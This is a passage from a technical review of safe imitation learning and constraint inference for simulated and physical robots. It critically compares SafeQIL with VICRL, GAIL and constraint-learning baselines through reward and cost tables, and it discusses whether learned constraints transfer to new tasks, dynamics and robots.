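| GAIL | 7.2 / 44.8 ± 18.6 | 11.9 / 34.0 ± 28.0 | 0.1 / 98.2 ± 81.5 | 0.8 / 88.0 ± 10.6 |
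| SAC, no constraint | 27.5 / 49.2 ± 2.2 | 58.8 / 392.2 ± 4.4 | 19.5 / 299.3 ± 20.6 | 1.5 / 245.4 ± 28.5 |
| PPO, no constraint (long settings) | 26.7 / 57.2 ± 1.7 | 32.6 / 408.7 ± 2.8 | 11.7 / 431.8 ± 40.2 | 0.7 / 238.6 ± 23.3 |
| Human demonstrator | 11.4 / 0 | 24.3 / 0 | 14.1 / 0 | 7.5 / 0 |

On PointGoal, SafeQIL's cost was 30% lower than that of unconstrained SAC, while VICRL had a higher cost than either unconstrained algorithm in the table. On PointCircle, VICRL had about a fifth of SafeQIL's cost and earned nearly the same reward. PointCircle resembles the robot tasks on which constraint inference had worked before, because pursuing reward there leads the agent directly over the boundary.

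VICRL also had the lower average cost on both car tasks, but its rewards were −14.1 and −9.1. The reward in these tasks mostly measures progress towards a target, so VICRL's robots on balance moved away from theirs. SafeQIL's rewards were also negative on both tasks, though less so. Neither method learned to press the buttons or push the box in any useful sense, so we can learn little from their costs about how to do these tasks safely.

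The averages on the car tasks are also very uncertain. A gap between two averages means little unless it is well above its standard error, which measures the uncertainty from averaging only a few runs. The cost gap between SafeQIL and VICRL is about 4.5 standard errors on PointGoal and 4.9 on PointCircle, but only 0.8 on CarButton and practically zero on CarPush. SafeQIL's spread on CarButton is larger than its average, and since costs can't be negative, at least one of its three runs there must have averaged more than 140.

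In their conclusion, Papadopoulos and Vouros write that SafeQIL "consistently reduces safety-violation costs compared to explicit constraint-inference baselines" on the four tasks. Anwar and colleagues' method did have a higher average cost than SafeQIL on every task with both settings, but VICRL had a lower average cost than SafeQIL on three. Papadopoulos and Vouros are more careful in the results section, where they claim lower costs only against Anwar and colleagues' method, and a more stable balance of reward and cost against VICRL.

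GAIL had a higher average cost than SafeQIL on all four tasks, but the gap never reached two standard errors. GAIL also earned more reward on three of the four, although it was trained without access to the reward. If SafeQIL's access to the reward were a large advantage, one would expect SafeQIL to earn more on most tasks.

With the partial exception of VICRL on PointCircle, none of the learners came close to the person they learned from, who had only a keyboard. On PointGoal, the demonstrator earned more than twice SafeQIL's reward with zero safety cost. Forty recordings were evidently too few for any of these methods to learn to act as safely as the demonstrator.

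### How a ratio chooses the winner

Because some methods were safer and others earned more, Papadopoulos and Vouros rank them by a trade-off ratio,

percentage fall in cost ÷ percentage fall in reward,

with both falls measured from unconstrained SAC. On PointGoal, SafeQIL's cost was 30.4% below SAC's and its reward 80.8% below, so its ratio is 0.38. A method that costs more than SAC is ruled out. If every method costs more than SAC, the one with the lowest cost wins.

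They also compute a stricter version, which adds one standard deviation to each average cost and subtracts one standard deviation from each average reward. They call this the robust analysis because it lowers the ranking of methods whose results vary a lot.

| Task | SafeQIL | VICRL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 0.38 (robust 0.32) | ruled out | 0.12 (robust: ruled out) |
| PointCircle | 1.71 (1.50) | 1.78 (1.76) | 1.14 (0.88) |
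| CarButton | 0.64 (0.39) | 0.51 (0.32) | 0.68 (0.34) |
| CarPush | 0.54 (0.37) | 0.11 (0.04) | 1.30 (0.58) |

SafeQIL wins only PointGoal by the ordinary ratio, but it also wins CarButton by the robust one. The paper names it the winner on both tasks. The argument for SafeQIL is that it does tolerably on every task, while VICRL and GAIL each do badly on at least one. This fairly describes the results by the robust ratio, where SafeQIL ranks first or second on every task.

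The ratio is a poor measure of safety, though. A robot that parked in a safe spot and never moved would collect no reward and no cost. Both would fall by 100%, giving a ratio of exactly 1, which is better than SafeQIL's ratio on three of the four tasks.

The ratio can also favour a dangerous policy. A method that lowered cost by 2% and reward by 1% would score 2, higher than anything in the table, but be almost as unsafe as plain SAC. Something like this happened on CarPush, where the long version of Anwar and colleagues' method scored 1.16 against SafeQIL's 0.54, even though its cost was three times SafeQIL's. It scored well because it lost little reward, and SAC had little to lose, having earned 1.5 on a task where the person earned 7.5.

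Someone with a real robot would more likely set a cost limit first, then compare the rewards of the methods that stay below it. With a limit of 10, only VICRL on PointCircle would qualify. At 40, SafeQIL would qualify on PointGoal and PointCircle, and VICRL on PointCircle and CarButton.

### Differences that have nothing to do with constraints

The methods being compared also differ in several ways. SafeQIL and GAIL run on SAC, while VICRL and Anwar and colleagues' method run on PPO. Without any constraint, PPO was already more dangerous than SAC on PointGoal and much more so on CarButton. The comparison by Hugessen and colleagues had the same weakness.

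The ratio also depends on the baseline, which is SAC for every method. Compared with the PPO run with the same settings, VICRL's reward on PointCircle fell by only 19%, and its ratio rises from 1.78 to about 5.1. On CarPush, the long version of Anwar and colleagues' method had a lower cost and a higher reward than its own unconstrained PPO. The formula would give this improvement a negative score.

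The methods also trained for different numbers of steps. SafeQIL and GAIL trained for one million, VICRL and the long version of Anwar and colleagues' method for three million, and the short version for half a million. SafeQIL therefore used fewer training steps than VICRL and the long version, but the differences make it harder to tell whether the short version failed because of its method or because it trained too little.

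The hyperparameter lists show a cost budget of exactly zero for both constraint learners. Anwar and colleagues had used a small positive budget, because no policy can meet a budget of zero under their network, so the multiplier would keep rising. The zero budget may have contributed to the very low rewards on the car tasks, but it can't explain the result on PointGoal, where VICRL kept most of its reward.

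Papadopoulos and Vouros first compared ready-made settings for the constraint learners on PointGoal, three for Anwar and colleagues' method and nine for VICRL. They kept the best, also used VICRL's best settings for a long version of Anwar and colleagues' method, and then tuned one regularisation weight for each task. For SafeQIL and GAIL, they tuned the weight of the discriminator's gradient penalty. The tuning effort looks comparable, but they don't describe separate runs for tuning and reporting. If the reported figures are the best of several noisy attempts, they overstate every method's performance, probably most for the most variable methods.

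The tests left out the most informative comparison for SafeQIL, the SAC-based reward correction of Hugessen and colleagues. SafeQIL's penalty for unfamiliar states also acts as a reward correction, but SafeQIL adds a value bound and a look-up of nearby demonstrations. Beating the SAC-based method would have shown that these additions help. The tests also left out plain behaviour cloning and SCOPIL, the earlier method by the two researchers who developed SafeQIL.

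### Removing one part at a time

Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SafeQIL on PointGoal with its parts removed one at a time. The last column applies their usual trade-off ratio to the averages, which they did not do for these variants.

| Version of SafeQIL | Reward | Cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5.3 ± 1.9 | 34.2 ± 2.7 | 0.38 |
| No value bound | 4.3 ± 4.4 | 29.0 ± 14.0 | 0.49 |
| Bound chosen without regard to similarity | 3.7 ± 2.5 | 30.3 ± 19.1 | 0.44 |
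| Value forced to equal the bound | −10.6 ± 7.8 | 15.5 ± 8.7 | 0.49 |
| No safety reward for unfamiliar states | 1.1 ± 0.9 | 45.0 ± 5.0 | 0.09 |
| No fitting to the demonstrations | −3.7 ± 1.0 | 8.4 ± 3.8 | 0.73 |
| No ordinary SAC term | 2.7 ± 1.8 | 15.4 ± 13.8 | 0.76 |

Removing the value bound lowered the average cost from 34.2 to 29.0 but raised its spread from 2.7 to 14.0. Papadopoulos and Vouros conclude that the bound makes safety more consistent. That may be true, but three runs are too few to estimate the spread well. If the bound made no difference and the costs followed a bell curve, two sets of three runs would still differ this much in spread about 7% of the time. There is no sign that the bound, the method's main new idea, makes the agent safer on average.

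The safety reward has the strongest support. Removing it raised the cost to 45.0, close to the 49.2 of unconstrained SAC, and also lowered the reward. No other removal raised the average cost. This result also fits the earlier worked update of a Q-value. A learned penalty for unfamiliar states therefore seems to be the agent's main protection, much as in a reward correction.

Fitting to the demonstrations and the ordinary SAC term mostly help the robot do the task. Without the fitting, the agent had a cost of only 8.4 but a negative reward, presumably because it had lost its main guide to what a good run looks like. Forcing the value to equal the bound, instead of staying below it, gave an even lower reward. The agent could then no longer tell a good unfamiliar state from a bad one with the same nearest demonstration.

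Removing the SAC term cut the cost by more than half but also halved the reward. By the ordinary ratio, five of the six reduced versions beat the complete method, and the one without the SAC term scores twice as high. By the robust ratio, only the version without the SAC term and the one without the fitting still beat the complete method. Papadopoulos and Vouros say that the complete version strikes the best balance. It earned the highest reward of the seven, but their own measure does not rank it first.

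Each reduced version also had its own setting for the discriminator's gradient penalty, at least where the paper lists one. This gives every version a fair chance, but some of the differences in results may come from that setting rather than the missing part.

### More demonstrations did not reliably help

More demonstrations should cover more of the safe region and leave less to guess. To check this, Papadopoulos and Vouros repeated PointGoal and CarPush with two, four and eight times as many demonstrations. Each cell gives the average reward and cost.

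| Task and method | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal, SafeQIL | 5.3 / 34.2 | 3.2 / 29.5 | 11.3 / 34.1 | 6.6 / 43.9 |
| PointGoal, VICRL | 21.9 / 63.0 | 0.4 / 33.0 | 21.1 / 62.9 | 12.8 / 54.8 |
| PointGoal, GAIL | 7.2 / 44.8 | 8.4 / 47.0 | 9.7 / 46.4 | 7.2 / 40.5 |
| CarPush, SafeQIL | −0.6 / 57.2 | −3.4 / 58.1 | −2.6 / 100.1 | −1.7 / 77.3 |
| CarPush, VICRL | −9.1 / 55.8 | −0.6 / 195.6 | 0.4 / 145.7 | −7.2 / 97.1 |
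| CarPush, GAIL | 0.8 / 88.0 | 0.2 / 91.0 | −0.6 / 148.2 | 1.1 / 125.0 |

Papadopoulos and Vouros report that nearly all the methods got worse as the data grew. This mostly holds on CarPush, where all three methods in the table had higher costs with 320 demonstrations than with 40. The short version of Anwar and colleagues' method was an exception, and its cost fell from 203 to 104.

The PointGoal results are less clear. SafeQIL did best with 160 demonstrations, when it earned about as much as the person at the same cost as before. Its ordinary ratio rose from 0.38 to 0.45 and then 0.52, before falling to 0.14 with 320 demonstrations. The robust ratio fell at every step because the results became more variable. Whether more data helped SafeQIL up to 160 demonstrations therefore depends on how much weight one gives to the variation across three runs.

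They attribute this to drift in the demonstrator's habits, since the larger sets were recorded over several sessions and the demonstrator may have solved the same situation differently on different days. A learner that receives only the current state then gets conflicting actions for what looks like one situation. A constraint learner has to fit one boundary around all of them, and SafeQIL may look up different value bounds for nearly identical states. They suggest giving the policy a memory of recent steps so that it can identify which driving style it is following.

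They did not test this explanation, but the demonstrator's scores give it some support. On CarPush, the average reward of the recordings rose from 7.5 for the first 40 to 9.0 for all 320. If each larger set includes the smaller ones, the last 160 recordings averaged about 9.3. The demonstrator was improving with practice, so at least something about the driving changed. A simple check would be to train on 40 recordings drawn at random from all the sessions. If drift is the problem, the results should be worse than with the original 40.

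Another possible explanation is that the swings in VICRL's cost reflect how strict tuning made it, not what it learned from the data. Papadopoulos and Vouros tuned its regularisation weight separately for each amount of data, and a larger weight pulls the learned constraint towards a prior that treats most behaviour as allowed. On CarPush, weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 went with costs of 56, 97, 146 and 196, although those weights were chosen for 40, 320, 160 and 80 demonstrations respectively. On PointGoal, weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7 went with costs of 33, 55, 63 and 63. VICRL's cost follows the weight far more closely than the number of demonstrations.

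VICRL's cost of 63.0 on PointGoal, the result that favours SafeQIL most, was obtained with a weight of 0.6. With a weight of 0.1 and twice the data, its cost fell to 33.0, close to SafeQIL's, but it earned almost no reward. A weight of 0.1 was presumably rejected during tuning on the original 40 demonstrations, but the paper does not report the rejected runs, so readers cannot tell what VICRL's cost would have been had it been tuned to be as cautious as SafeQIL.

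Some differences in SafeQIL's reported results could be due to chance. On CarPush, with the gradient-penalty weight unchanged, its cost rose from 57 with 40 demonstrations to 77 with 320, but this increase is smaller than its standard error.

### Evidence from other groups

As of early December 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication or any other test of SafeQIL. Papadopoulos and Vouros have released their code and demonstrations, which a replication could use.

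The closest independent comparison is by Zhang and colleagues, who tested their constraint learner CF-KKT against several offline methods, including the value-based imitation method IQ-Learn. IQ-Learn is a weak stand-in for SafeQIL because it does not use the task reward, adds no penalty for unfamiliar states and, in these tests, was trained without interacting with the environment.

In the four small mazes, the policy from IQ-Learn, the value-based method, spent on average 6% of its time in unsafe areas, compared with 7.5% for CF-KKT and 18% for ICSDICE, the earlier offline constraint learner. But IQ-Learn reached the goal from only about 9 of 20 starting points, compared with about 18 for ICSDICE. In the maze where IQ-Learn was safest, with violations 0.1% of the time, it reached the goal from 5. The constraint learners also had help that IQ-Learn lacked, because a planner and a hand-built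 controller steered once the map was ready.

On the simulated robots, IQ-Learn did worse. With IQ-Learn, the ant with a speed limit broke it on only 6 steps in 1,000, but its reward was 65, compared with 1,257 for ICSDICE. The ant with limited joint speeds broke its limit on 145 steps and the hopping robot on 134, and both had more violations and less reward than with ICSDICE. CF-KKT had fewer violations than IQ-Learn on all three robots and far more reward. Explicit constraint learning was both safer and more useful in these tests, although they are better evidence about pure imitation than about a method that, like SafeQIL, also pursues the reward.

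The tests of OSIL by Burnwal and colleagues do not settle the question either, because they relied on recordings of unsafe behaviour.

A third approach combines an explicit safety function with adversarial imitation. Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, learn a function h(s) that should be positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Control engineers call this a barrier function. The discriminator scores each step from s to s′ by

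h(s′) − h(s) + α(h(s)),

where α is a function that grows with h and sets how fast the robot may approach danger. For example, let α(h) be 0.1h and let the robot be in a state with an h of 1. A step to 0.95 scores 0.05 and is acceptable, while a step to 0.8 scores −0.1. Near the boundary h is small, so only very small steps towards it still score above zero.

Training raises the score on the expert's steps and lowers it on the learner's, so a safe place that nobody demonstrated looks dangerous, as in SafeQIL. The learner needs only the expert's states, not actions, rewards or safety labels.

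Vishwakarma and colleagues added this form of discriminator to three existing imitation methods and tested them on a simulated car. They report significantly fewer collisions than with the unmodified methods. They also ran the approach on a physical robot with obstacle layouts that were not in its training. These results support giving the discriminator an explicit notion of safety, but the study compared the approach only with other imitation learners, not with constraint inference or a regularised value function.

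## Does what was learned carry over to new tasks and environments?

Most of the tests so far kept the agent on the task and in the environment that the expert had demonstrated. But a main reason for learning safety separately from the task is to reuse it elsewhere, where the reward, the dynamics or the agent can change. A new reward gives the agent a different task, as when a car that learned from trips to the office has to drive to the airport. New dynamics change where an action leads, as on a wet road. A new agent, such as a lorry in place of the car, has its own dynamics and often its own sensors and controls, so a function of the old agent's state may not accept the new agent's state as input.

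The approaches differ in what they produce for reuse. Constraint inference produces a cost function that doesn't include the task reward. Reward correction produces a penalty whose size suits one particular reward. Value regularisation produces Q-values, which sum future rewards for one task under one policy and one set of transition probabilities.

### A penalty that a new reward can outbid

Yue and colleagues extend the two-route example to show why a reward correction is hard to transfer to a new environment. With the original rewards of 2 for route A and 1 for route B, the learner adds a correction of −(1 + b) to the forbidden cell on route A, where b is positive. Route A is then worth 1 − b, so the agent takes route B, as the expert did. In the new environment, the reward is 2 + b for route A and 1 − b for route B. With the old correction, route A is worth (2 + b) − (1 + b) = 1, which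 is more than 1 − b, so the agent drives through the forbidden cell. If b is 0.1, changing each reward by 0.1 undoes the safe behaviour. A hard constraint inferred from the same demonstrations forbids the cell whatever the rewards are.

A correction of −1,000 would still have worked after the change, and it fits the demonstrations just as well, since they set no upper limit on the penalty. But training is unlikely to produce a penalty that large. The penalty grows while the learner enters the cell more often than the expert does, and its growth slows once the learner stays out, so it ends up about large enough for the old rewards.

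Yue and colleagues also work through a small grid example, with a discount of 0.7, a reward of 10 at the goal and a correction of −3 on a forbidden cell along the shortest path. Just before that cell, going straight on is worth 1.9 and the detour 2.4, so the agent takes the detour. In the new environment the reward at the goal is 20, and in four cells the agent's moves go astray 30% of the time. Going straight on is now worth 6.8 and the detour 4.0, so the agent enters the forbidden cell. The larger reward alone would have caused this, because in this grid the agent abandons the detour once the reward at the goal is slightly more than 12.

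The correction had given the expert's action a lead over the forbidden one, 0.5 in the grid. Their theorem shows that, in general, the correction fails if the new environment raises the Q-value of the forbidden action, relative to all the other actions, by more than this lead. Changes in the reward, the transition probabilities and the agent's later behaviour all contribute to that rise. The expected future cost of an action depends only on the last two, because it does not include the task reward.

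### What a hard constraint guarantees elsewhere

For hard constraints, Yue and colleagues prove that an inferred cost function carries some safety over to a new environment. Their result concerns state-action pairs in which the action would earn more reward than the expert's own behaviour and only the constraint rules it out. They assume that the old and new environments share at least one such pair. If the error in estimating the cost function is small enough, the agent avoids every shared pair in the new environment, because the learned cost of each pair is positive and a budget of zero rules out any policy that might take the action.

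The guarantee covers only the overlap, which is a serious limit for new tasks. In the earlier example, the expert had no reason to take the third route, which was worth −2 and ended at a cliff, so the smallest constraint that fits the demonstrations gives that route no cost. If a new task gives a reward of 5 for a delivery along it, an agent with the inferred cost function will take the route to the cliff. The lemma still holds, because the route was not tempting in the original task and so lies outside the overlap. Demonstrations of more tasks make the overlap larger, which is another argument for the multi-task method of Kim and colleagues.

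An agent could also stay safe by avoiding everything the expert did not do, but Yue and colleagues point out that this sacrifices reward. They therefore bound how much an agent loses when it reuses a learned cost function. The bound depends on two quantities. The first combines the error in the learned cost with the angle between the old and new transition probabilities, which is zero when they are the same. The second is the loss that the learned cost would cause if only the reward had changed. The bound requires that the true constraint be the same in both environments, that the agent receive an entropy bonus, and that every policy visit every safe state with some minimum frequency.

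The bound is too loose to be of much numerical use. It divides the loss from the new reward by a constant that contains the factor exp(−2R / ((1 − γ)α)), where R is the largest magnitude of the penalised reward and α is the weight of the entropy bonus. With R = 1, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, this factor is e^−200, so the bound is enormous unless the loss from the new reward is essentially zero.

### Soft constraints carry over less well

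A learned cost function can also fail in a new environment when the budget is positive. Suppose that the true cost of the forbidden cell is 1 and the budget is 0.8, without discounting. An expert who never randomises must avoid the cell. A learned cost of 0.85 explains this equally well, because it also exceeds 0.8. In the new environment, the move into the cell succeeds only 90% of the time, and otherwise the agent slips to one side. The shortest path now has an expected true cost of 0.9, which is over the budget. Its expected learned cost is only 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765, which is within the budget, so the agent takes a path that the true constraint forbids.

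Yue and colleagues restore the guarantee for soft constraints by assuming that the transition probabilities stay the same and that the best policies in the old environment are still best in the new one. These assumptions exclude most cases where someone would want to transfer a constraint.

A learned cost function still has an advantage over a reward correction when only the reward changes. Yue and colleagues tested this with a soft constraint in one of their grids, raising the reward for reaching the goal from its original value of 1 in steps of 0.2. The reward correction kept the agent safe only up to 1.4, while the cost function kept it safe up to 2, the highest value they tried.

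### The gridworld and robot tests

The main experiments used four 7-by-7 grids with hard constraints, where the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding forbidden cells. The learner inferred either a cost function or a reward correction in the original environment, where the reward for reaching the goal was 1 and 5% of the agent's moves were random. In the new environments, 10% of the moves were random and the goal rewards were 2, 7, 7 and 15. Policies learned there with the reward corrections still had costs above zero. With the inferred cost functions, the costs fell to zero and the rewards approached the expert's.

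These tests were hard for reward corrections. Within each grid the goal and the forbidden cells stayed in place, so the tests mainly checked whether a penalty learned with a goal reward of 1 would still deter the agent when that reward was up to 15 times larger. The theory already implied that it might not. The tests were fairly easy for cost functions, because a detour that avoids the forbidden cells remains a good route when the reward for reaching the goal is larger.

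The change in the HalfCheetah test was much smaller. Yue and colleagues multiplied the robot's rewards by 1.1 and added noise to its observations. The corrections again failed to prevent violations, and the cost function generalised better. Because both changes were made at once, the results do not show which one caused the failure. Yue and colleagues also used the basic version of the reward-correction method, without the refinements that had improved its results.

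### Moving the penalty as a constraint

Hugessen and colleagues had already answered the objection about transfer in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They use inverse reinforcement learning to find the penalty, without a constrained solver, and argue that this penalty equals the constraint's cost function up to a positive factor. For a new task, they therefore suggest reusing it as a cost function and letting a constrained solver find a new Lagrange multiplier, rather than adding the same penalty to the new reward.

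This is compatible with the result of Yue and colleagues, who transfer the penalty without changing its size. With b at 0.1, the learner puts a penalty of 1.1 on the forbidden cell. In the new environment, route A leads by 2.1 − 0.9 = 1.2, so the old penalty is too small. If the penalty becomes a cost function with a budget of zero, the solver raises the multiplier until the agent leaves route A, which happens just above 1.2 / 1.1 ≈ 1.09. The learned penalty is then used to locate the danger, while the solver determines how large the penalty must be.

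The learner therefore avoids a constrained solver during inference but needs one for every new task. The penalty must also work as a cost function. Hugessen and colleagues keep theirs from going much below zero, partly so that it transfers more easily. Yue and colleagues allow any correction that makes the expert optimal, including a bonus for driving along route B, but no multiplier can turn that bonus into a ban on the forbidden cell.

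Someone also has to choose a budget, because a neural network's penalty is rarely exactly zero in safe places, so a budget of zero might rule out every policy. Hugessen and colleagues base their case for transfer on their equivalence theorem, and their main experiments use only the original tasks.

### The same line on the floor for different robots

In 2021, Anwar and colleagues took a constraint learned from the simulated Ant robot, which must not go back past a position of −3, and used it to train two other agents. One was an Ant with two of its legs disabled. The other was Point, a simple robot that earns reward for moving counter-clockwise around a circle with a radius of 10, a path that goes well past −3.

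The Ant's state has 113 numbers, and most describe joints that Point doesn't have. So for this transfer, Anwar and colleagues retrained the constraint network on only the Ant's horizontal position. They then used the learned cost function to solve the constrained problem for each new agent.

Over five seeds, both new agents reached expert performance. Two simpler methods also produced constraints that prevented every violation. However, the agents trained under those constraints earned less reward than an agent that ignored the constraint, even though each episode in this test ended at the first violation. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the two methods' constraints forbade too much.

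One of the two simpler methods, which keeps retraining a classifier, matched the main method on the original Ant, but its constraint failed to transfer. Good behaviour on the original task is therefore weak evidence that a constraint will transfer. The failure may come from how the classifier trains. Its output drifts towards one half once the learner behaves like the expert, so it can guide the learner during training but is a poor indicator of danger afterwards.

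The experiment's conditions also favoured transfer, because the constraint was a fixed line in space, the same for any robot, and the researchers knew that position was the input that mattered. Without knowing the constraint, they would have had to guess which of the 113 numbers to keep.

### Splitting a reward into task and constraint

The transfers above assume that someone knows the task reward. Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, start from demonstrations alone. Their method, transferable constraint learning (TCL), infers one overall reward by inverse reinforcement learning and splits it into

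overall reward = task reward + residual.

TCL looks for the task reward that, on its own, comes closest to reproducing the learned behaviour. This reward may depend only on features that a person has chosen, such as the distance to the goal. The residual is what the task reward cannot explain, and the cost function is its negative.

For a new task, the user writes a new reward and solves a constrained problem with the cost function already learned and a new multiplier, much as Hugessen and colleagues later proposed. The cost of each step is limited to the largest cost of any demonstrated step, so everything the expert did is allowed. One careless step in the demonstrations can therefore loosen the limit for every later task.

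Jang and colleagues tested TCL on three simulated tasks with 32 demonstrations each. The agent had to carry an object on a tray without tilting the object by more than 15 degrees, follow a wall at a set distance, or wipe a curved surface with enough force. The tray-carrying demonstrations used a bar-shaped object, and the 6,000 test cases included two new objects and new starting points. TCL succeeded in up to 89.1% of cases. With the new objects, its lead over the next best method, by Anwar and colleagues, reached 72%. That method and two others performed about equally well when the start and goal resembled the demonstrations, but all three did much worse with new objects.

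To see why, Jang and colleagues compared the inferred costs with the true task reward in a simpler reaching task. TCL's costs were almost uncorrelated with the reward, while the other methods' costs were strongly correlated with it, so those methods' constraints included part of the old task. They also ran TCL on a real robot arm, which learned the tray constraint from 16 demonstrations with the bar and then carried a T-shaped object without large tilts. The arm still had to practise for about two hours.

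How TCL splits the reward into a task reward and a residual depends on the features a person chooses for the task reward. If the task reward can contain only the distance to the goal, a driver's liking for the scenic road ends up in the residual, and TCL treats the ordinary road as dangerous. The other methods in the comparison used a hand-written task reward, while TCL infers it, so some of TCL's lead may come from that difference.

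### When a constraint contains the old robot's dynamics

Qadri and colleagues also work out what happens when a robot inherits a backward reachable tube learned from another robot with different controls.

The car in the earlier example needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, so the constraint learned from it forbids driving at that speed within 25 metres of the tree. A sports car that brakes at 10 metres per second squared needs only 20 metres, so the constraint is too strict for it. If a new task starts the sports car 22 metres from the tree at 20 metres per second, no policy satisfies the constraint, although the car could stop in time.

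At 20 metres per second, a lorry that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 50 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from the tree, it is outside the car's tube but certain to crash. The inherited constraint is therefore too loose if an engineer uses it only to check whether the present state is allowed. An algorithm that optimises the lorry's whole trajectory under the constraint avoids this problem, because it finds that starting to brake any later than 50 metres from the tree would take the lorry into the forbidden set.

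Qadri and colleagues say that a constraint from a moderately agile robot will also make a clumsier one too cautious. That does not follow if the two robots differ only in how strong their controls are. If the lorry follows a path that keeps it clear of the tree for good, the car could avoid the tree from any state on that path by copying the lorry's control inputs. None of those states is in the car's tube, so the inherited constraint allows the lorry's path. Moving a constraint from a more agile robot to a less agile one therefore does not reduce performance, provided that somebody optimises a new policy. Moving it the other way does reduce performance.

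Besides combining the constraints of several robots, Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint from features that do not depend on the robot's dynamics, such as the Ant's horizontal position. A constraint based only on position cannot include a stopping distance that varies with speed, so the new robot has to learn that distance in its own training. CF-KKT, the method of Zhang and colleagues, partly achieves the same goal by fitting the dynamics and the constraint as separate models. Errors in the dynamics model can still distort the constraint, and Zhang and colleagues analyse how sensitive the recovered constraint is to these errors when its mathematical form is known.

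Learned rewards can also fail when the dynamics change. Potential shaping is harmless only because each shaping term cancels against a later one. In the earlier example, the agent received a penalty of 9 for entering a cell and got the same value back on the next step. If the action reaches the cell only half the time in the new environment, the agent still loses 9 but gets back 4.5 on average, so the action looks 4.5 worse than it is.

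Demonstrations under several different dynamics can remove this ambiguity. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to do this with few demonstrations. Their method first cycles through all the available dynamics to get a reliable estimate of the reward. It then collects demonstrations in whichever dynamics would most reduce the remaining uncertainty. They prove a bound on the number of samples the method needs to learn a reward that transfers to any dynamics, and the rate does not depend on how many dynamics are available. Nobody appears to have proved an equivalent result for constraints.

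### Filtering another controller's actions

An inferred constraint can also supervise a controller that someone has already built. Yang and Sibai do this in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (October 2025). They use the constraint to train a barrier function B, which is meant to be positive only in safe states. At every moment, a reference controller that knows nothing about safety proposes a control u_ref, and the filter replaces it with the control u that solves

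minimise the distance between u and u_ref, subject to (rate of change of B under u) + α(B) ≥ 0,

where α(B) grows with B. Suppose a robot drives towards a wall, B is its distance from the wall minus 1 metre, and α(B) equals B. At 2 metres from the wall B is 1, so the robot may approach at up to 1 metre per second. If the controller asks for 3, the filter allows 1, and if it asks for 0.5, the filter changes nothing.

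Training needs the expert's demonstrations, the reference controller and a known model of the dynamics. The reference controller drives the system from random starting points. The learner uses the current constraint to label the states reached as safe or unsafe, and trains the barrier function on these labels. It then runs the controller with the filter on, compares the result with the expert's trajectories and updates the constraint. The filter replaces the constrained solver. In most of the experiments, Yang and Sibai saved time by training the barrier function only in the last round and using a simple search over possible controls in earlier rounds.

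They compared the result with a barrier function trained on the true labels and with an earlier method that treats the edge of the recorded region as unsafe. Each cell gives the collision rate, then the rate of reaching the goal.

| Simulated system | Inferred labels | True labels | Edge of the recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot with an obstacle | 0% / 81% | 0% / 86% | 0% / 10% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% / 99.8% | 0.6% / 99.4% | 5% / 95% |
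| Car at a fixed speed | 1.8% / 97.6% | 0.3% / 99.6% | 69% / 6% |
| Flying quadrotor | 17% / 77% | 1.5% / 98% | 75% / 0% |

The inferred labels worked nearly as well as the true ones on the pendulum and the car, but much worse on the quadrotor, which has six state dimensions. The shortcut caused part of that gap, and without it the quadrotor's collision rate fell to 9%.

Because the filter contains no task reward, an engineer could put it in front of a different controller for the same machine. The tests don't show how well this would work, because each system kept the reference controller it was trained with. For example, the point robot's demonstrations stayed close to the obstacle, so the learner also marked the open space further away as unsafe, and the filter would hold back a new controller that needed to go there. Performance was also very sensitive to the threshold that separates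 safe from unsafe labels, which Yang and Sibai set between 0.3 and 0.6 depending on the system. A different machine would need more changes, because a less agile one may have no control strong enough to satisfy the condition on B.

### What SafeQIL would have to relearn

Papadopoulos and Vouros report no transfer test for SafeQIL, and the method learns little that could transfer. Its Q-values combine the task reward, the penalty for unfamiliar states and the value of what comes next, and nobody can recover the safety part from the sum.

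A new reward would require retraining both the Q-function and the policy. An engineer could recompute the rewards on the old recordings, but these would still show the expert doing the old task. Suppose the recordings show trips to the office and the new task gives a reward of 10 for reaching the airport. The recorded trips would then earn no reward. SafeQIL uses the value of the nearest recorded step to set an upper bound on the value of unfamiliar states, so it would pull the Q-values of the road to the airport towards zero. The discriminator would also penalise that road, because no recording shows it. A new task would therefore need new demonstrations, as it does with cloning.

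New dynamics would make the recordings misleading, because one of SafeQIL's loss terms fits Q-values to the recorded sequence of states, including the state that followed each action. For example, a car recorded braking late on a dry road stops in time. On ice it would not, but training on the old recording would still give late braking a high value.

The discriminator could not be used as a constraint either, for the same reason that the classifier failed to transfer from the Ant. Splitting the Q-function into two separate critics, as Hugessen and colleagues do, would keep the old task reward out of the safety estimates. The safety critic would still estimate the future costs of the old policy in the old environment, so it would also need more training, though from a better starting point.
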